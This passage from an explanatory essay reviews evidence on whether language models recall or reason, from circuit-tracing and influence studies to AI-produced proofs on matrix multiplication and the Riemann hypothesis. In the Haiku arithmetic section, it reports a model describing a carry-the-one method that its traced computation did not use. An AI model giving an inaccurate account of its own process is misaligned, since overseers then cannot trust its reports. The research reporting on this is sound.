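Later work has found related mechanisms in other networks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a network trained on modular multiplication turns it into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating network trained on pictures of modular sums also learns to use trigonometric identities. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings lead to different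 mechanisms for the same task.

### Recall and calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Commercial models are much harder to analyze. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using the method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The method replaces part of the model with a more readable substitute made of "features", units that tend to respond to something recognizable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers trace which features activate which others on a given prompt, then test their account by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original model.

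The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have stored that whole association, and the trace does show a direct path from Dallas to Austin. But the trace also shows a two-step path, in which Dallas activates features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce Austin. To test the two-step path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. The model recalled the individual facts, but it combined them through an intermediate step that is not in the prompt.

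The model also computes 36 + 59 by two parallel routes. One uses features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 indicates that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues call the last-digit features a lookup table and compare them to the table of one-digit sums that people memorize. That table has 100 entries, while there are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The model retrieves part of the answer, estimates another part and combines them, so it need not have stored the result. This is a learned procedure in the sense used here, although one of its components is the kind of lookup that Bupe describes.

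The last-digit features are also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year, which is 1959 plus 36, or 1995, and the same 6-and-9 feature is active. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A stored answer to "what is 36 + 59?" would not easily explain this.

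When asked how it had found 95, however, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace did not show this procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in their training data, separately from learning to do it. A model's textbook explanation is therefore poor evidence that it used the textbook method, and a critic could fairly describe the explanation as recall.

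Ameisen and colleagues call the addition mechanism a "Graph of Heuristics", adapting Nikankin and colleagues' phrase for arithmetic in LLMs, "bag of heuristics". A set of separate rules for adding two-digit numbers may not work for ten-digit ones, and these traces don't show whether it does.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, also found that arithmetic depends on specialized mechanisms. They estimated how much a model's average prediction error rises when its parameters are changed in different directions. Changes that affect many texts raise the average sharply, while changes that affect only a few memorized passages barely move it. Removing the directions with little effect on the average made a 7-billion-parameter model recite far less training text. It also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts, but largely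 spared logical reasoning and questions whose answers were in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues think arithmetic suffered because it uses narrow mechanisms that few other tasks share, not necessarily because the model had memorized the sums.

### Which documents influence an answer

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) traced models' answers back to their training data. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which involved short calculations, the slope of a line or simple equations. For each answer, the researchers ranked 5 million training documents by their estimated influence on it.

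The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to repeat millions of times. Ruis and colleagues approximated the result with the formula

influence of x = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x).

L(x) is the model's error on document x, and f is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the answer. The gradients, marked ∇, show how L and f change when the parameters change slightly. H describes how strongly the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place. The formula estimates which way the document shifted the parameters and whether that shift made the answer more likely.

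The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30 per cent of those put to the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. Many of the missing answers were still in the data. For 13 of the 20 short calculations, the researchers found the result of an intermediate step elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but those documents had little influence.

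The documents that did influence the models' answers to mathematics questions often explained a method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included some that showed how to calculate a slope, either as a formula or as program code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Answers to factual questions mostly depended on a different set of documents for each question.

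This is good evidence against retrieval for these questions, and it fits the recombination version of Bupe's claim, since the methods came from the training data. But the 5 million documents contain only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of what the models trained on. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the decisive documents could be so rare that the sample missed them, in which case the models might be retrieving answers. They consider this unlikely, partly because the method documents are obviously relevant and partly because subtraction and multiplication of small numbers are common. They also left out data from the later instruction training and chose types of problem that the models solved at least 80 per cent of the time.

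### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a more general difference between recall and reasoning questions. They recorded the internal activity of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters just before each began its answer. Subtracting the average activity for recall questions from the average for reasoning questions gave a direction, r. They could then strengthen or weaken this direction by replacing the activity h with h + αr, where α sets the size and sign of the change.

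The direction separated the two groups of questions across several subjects and languages. Strengthening it raised LLaMA3-8B's score on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 49.0 to 53.1 per cent, and pushing it the other way improved the model's answers to recall questions. The effects ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma2-9B on one set of reasoning questions to none for Mistral-7B on mathematics in several languages.

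Weakening the direction hurt the models more on GSM-Symbolic, the rewritten version of GSM8K, than on GSM8K itself. Weakening it slightly even improved their GSM8K scores a little. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some GSM8K questions in training and partly answered them from memory. If so, the same model may recall the answer to one problem and work out the answer to a close variant.

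It is less clear that the direction represents reasoning itself. Another LLM, GPT-4o, sorted many of the questions into reasoning and recall, and the direction might only distinguish questions that call for calculation. The researchers also chose which way to push the models along the direction for each kind of question and tuned the strength on separate examples, so the gains do not show that the models choose well on their own.

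### How widely the procedures apply

Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases "existence proofs". In a test on a smaller model, the readable substitute chose the same next token as the original only half the time. The researchers correct for such differences when they trace a prompt, but the corrections are unexplained. The method also doesn't explain attention, the process by which the model selects which earlier words to draw on. For example, the model picks 1945 when a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, but the trace doesn't explain how it recognized the right option.

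Earlier studies that Lindsey and colleagues cite found that models combine facts in this way in some cases but not others, so one successful two-step answer doesn't show that a model always does. One explanation is that a network processes a prompt through its layers in a fixed order. If "Texas" emerges only in a late layer, the layers that could have supplied its capital have already run. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes a similar problem in edited models, which can repeat a newly inserted fact but fail to use it in questions that need several steps.

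Writing out the intermediate steps can help because the model then reads "Texas" as part of its input and can start again from the first layer. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), models without such reasoning played no better than random in positions for which their training data had little relevant material. Reasoning improved their play, but each additional token helped less in those positions than in familiar ones.

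## Solutions to problems that had no known answer

People already knew all the methods that researchers have found inside models, such as adding angles on a circle. Open problems test the retrieval version of Bupe's claim more directly, because the training data should contain no solution to retrieve. Mathematics suits this test because a computer can check the result. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, authors spell out every step, and a small program checks that each follows from the earlier ones. A half-remembered proof with one wrong inequality fails. An old paper could still contain a solution that nobody noticed, but this is hard to believe for a question that specialists have studied as closely as how many operations matrix multiplication requires.

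### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the textbook method takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the product, or n³ in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The same method works on blocks of a larger matrix, and on blocks within those blocks, so doubling n multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. The total therefore grows as n to the power 2.81, since 2 to the power 2.81 is about 7. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power that any method can approach.

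*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that decades of refinements had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent cannot go below 2 because the product has n² entries to compute. Many researchers expected the true exponent to be exactly 2, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described "exponent two" as mathematicians' goal. The table compares the exponents for n = 1,000.

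| Exponent | Where it comes from | Operations, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | textbook method | 1 billion |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 270 million |
| 2.371 | best method known in 2024 | 13 million |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, 2026 | 5.6 million |
| 2 | what many expected | 1 million |

The constants can be enormous, so the table describes how the work grows and not how long a real computer would take. Maier expects no effect on practical computing.

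On 2 October 2026, OpenAI released a machine-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, over the complex numbers. The proof showed that sufficiently fast methods exist but did not give one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an explicit method. Like Strassen, Pass found an identity and applied it to blocks within blocks. The identity comes from a "packing", which uses linear operations to reduce many multiplications of polynomials to fewer. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gave an explicit method. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the bound to every field, meaning every number system where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. They also showed that this kind of argument could not get below 9/4, but left open whether a different kind could.

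OpenAI's next paper, released on 24 November, proved that no method can multiply n-by-n matrices with a number of operations proportional to n². Earlier lower bounds, such as 2.5n², had left that possibility open. The paper showed that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. For n = 1,000, that is about 2.8 million.

The proof works by contradiction. It assumes that some method beats 9/4 and uses that method to shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating this enough times would make the network smaller than a separate theorem allows.

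OpenAI formalized the result in Lean as the statement that the exponent equals 9/4 over every field. The Lean version leaves out division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that this does not change the exponent over infinite fields. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (the website Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean proof of the theorem about list-testing networks, and two different checking programs accepted it.

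Retrieval cannot account for this, because there was no proof to retrieve, and most earlier writing on the question suggested a different answer. Blending is hardly a better explanation. A system that averaged published figures might produce 2.25, which lies between 2 and 2.371, but it would have no proof. No earlier proof had raised the lower bound above a constant times n², so averaging those proofs would not have produced one that did.

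### How many problems, and who chose them

The matrix papers are among the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026 (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). The newsletter issue *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, after a sign error was found. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs in the release and confirming that they were internally consistent.

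A list of solved problems leaves out the failed attempts, which are needed to calculate how often models succeed. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said when the company announced these solutions that it had tried other problems without success, though without spending much on each. But one solution that a model could not have recalled is enough to refute the retrieval version of Bupe's claim.

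Luck also can't explain long proofs. A program that guessed at random and kept whatever passed the Lean check would publish only correct proofs, but if a proof required 300 decisions with two plausible options each, the program would face about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possibilities. The checker can reject bad attempts, but the model has to be good at choosing steps to produce a correct one.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved matches the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib,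 Lean's shared library of mathematics, and had run the proof through several independently written checkers.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain by selection, because people had named it for decades beforehand as the result to watch for. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that one could reasonably ask whether earlier famous problems had merely turned out to be easy for AI.

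But it is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from one prompt each. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) does not know how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill with AI systems and how much reflects better models and more computing power. Alpöge takes credit for steering the work towards a promising analogy, but also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by McBurnett).

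The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, ironically uses "stochastic parrots", a 2021 term for LLMs as mindless mimics. The irony is fair against anyone who thinks that models only repeat text, but someone who thinks that they recombine known methods has a stronger reply.

### Known techniques and new ideas

Thane Ruthenis argues that AI has produced no new mathematical ideas in a 2026 post in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a thread started on the forum LessWrong in 2024. The post followed OpenAI's announcement that September of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and it does not discuss the Riemann proof. Ruthenis calls all AI results up to then "conceptually stale", describing them as counterexamples or similar constructions that take a great deal of work to assemble but are made from known pieces in predictable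 ways. Ruthenis adds that new ideas can be small, so if LLMs could have them, one would expect a few small ones to have appeared before a result as large as Navier–Stokes.

Several mathematicians' accounts fit this description. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge and LLMs on the closely related Euler equations, credited the ideas behind their approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), who quotes Buckmaster's statement, complains that OpenAI's model did not properly cite the work that the whole approach was based on. Freedman (2026), in *Mathematicians*, finds that talking to models reveals how much existing mathematics could be applied to a problem, and thinks they excel at tidying up loose ends. The October bound on matrix multiplication also fits, since Pass describes it as an argument within a framework that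 Strassen created.

A specialist reacted in a more mixed way to another OpenAI proof, which concerns games for cooperating players who share quantum systems, and how their chance of winning falls when they play many copies at once. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, whose author had written an earlier paper on the problem, says the proof starts where that paper stopped and gets further with techniques that experts in neighbouring fields probably know collectively. But the model's account of its reasoning contains "a leap of intuition" about which mathematical object to use, and does not explain where that idea came from.

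The part of Ruthenis's argument about counterexamples no longer holds. A counterexample refutes a general statement with a single exception, whereas the Riemann proof covers infinitely many zeros and the November theorem on matrices covers every possible method. Neither proof settles whether the techniques were new, because mathematicians can also prove general theorems with existing tools. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

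Whether that counts against novelty depends on what a new idea is. Steven Byrnes, in the first reply to Ruthenis, suggests judging by how hard the work is for readers to understand. He says other people have to spend days or months building up new concepts to understand great mathematics, whereas mathematicians with the right background can follow what an LLM did straight away. So far, they have not been able to do that with the Riemann proof. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in the Lean community, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". But this might only be because the proof is so long, and Alpöge expects others to shorten it greatly.

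Byrnes's test also excludes some human work that nobody would call stale. Strassen's seven multiplications started a field, yet anyone who remembers school algebra can check them in a few minutes without learning a new concept. Requiring the parts to be new would exclude even more. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by way of a conjecture about elliptic curves that others had made, after Ken Ribet had shown that enough of that conjecture would imply the theorem. Wiles also used methods that other number theorists had developed, but it does not follow that he was interpolating.

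*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to Move 37, an unexpected and very strong move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Ruthenis had used the same comparison to describe what AI mathematics lacked. The comparison is useful because the rules of Go allow only a limited set of moves in any position, so Move 37 was already available and the new part was recognizing that it was good.

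The Riemann proof may contain an equivalent, a step that Alpöge credits to Claude. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument for an easier version of the problem. That argument needs a property called multiplicity, which is hard to find among the whole numbers. Work on a simpler setting led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, a construction from number theory. Claude then suggested making the chain about √X links long for numbers up to X. Theta lifts were already established, but Alpöge expected the length of the chain to astonish other mathematicians.

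If specialists come to agree, a defender of the recombination version must either accept the step as a new idea, which would make that version false, or say that it still only combines known parts. In the second case, Wiles's proof also only combines known parts, and the claim no longer separates LLMs from mathematicians. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, suggests treating a new idea in a model's output as a source of communal pride for mathematicians. That is a sensible way to share credit, but it doesn't explain how the model produced the idea.

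### Work that a program cannot check

Ruthenis's second argument concerns how models acquire these abilities. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works only where a program can check the answer, and Ruthenis thinks the resulting skills do not carry over to other work. If so, models might generalize impressively within mathematics and still be poor at tasks that no program can check.

Claude's written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and its first theorem opened by observing that a number different from ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½. Alpöge thought publishing it would be inappropriate and released only the Lean code. Mathematicians can use Lean to confirm that a proof is correct, but not to judge whether a reader would learn anything from it.

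In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) lists thinking up theorems, trying to prove them, writing them down and reorganizing the result until it is clear as parts of doing mathematics. Dynomight writes that AI often does in minutes what used to take hours, but is still "pretty bad" at some of these activities, and estimates an overall productivity gain of only about 50 per cent. This is one person's impression from October 2026, and the gain is limited partly by the time a human needs to understand the results.

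People also still decide which questions are worth asking. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to keep making that choice themselves instead of waiting to see what happens to their field. But this argument is about who should choose, and it would hold even if models could choose well.

The matrix paper contains a more direct hint that proving a result and recognizing its importance are separate abilities. The theorem about list-testing networks implies that ordinary circuits for the same task must grow more than proportionally with the length of the list. Mathematicians had sought such a bound since the 1970s, according to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026). The model proved the theorem as a step towards its result on matrices, and two outside mathematicians were the first to point out its importance, which OpenAI's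 staff had missed too.
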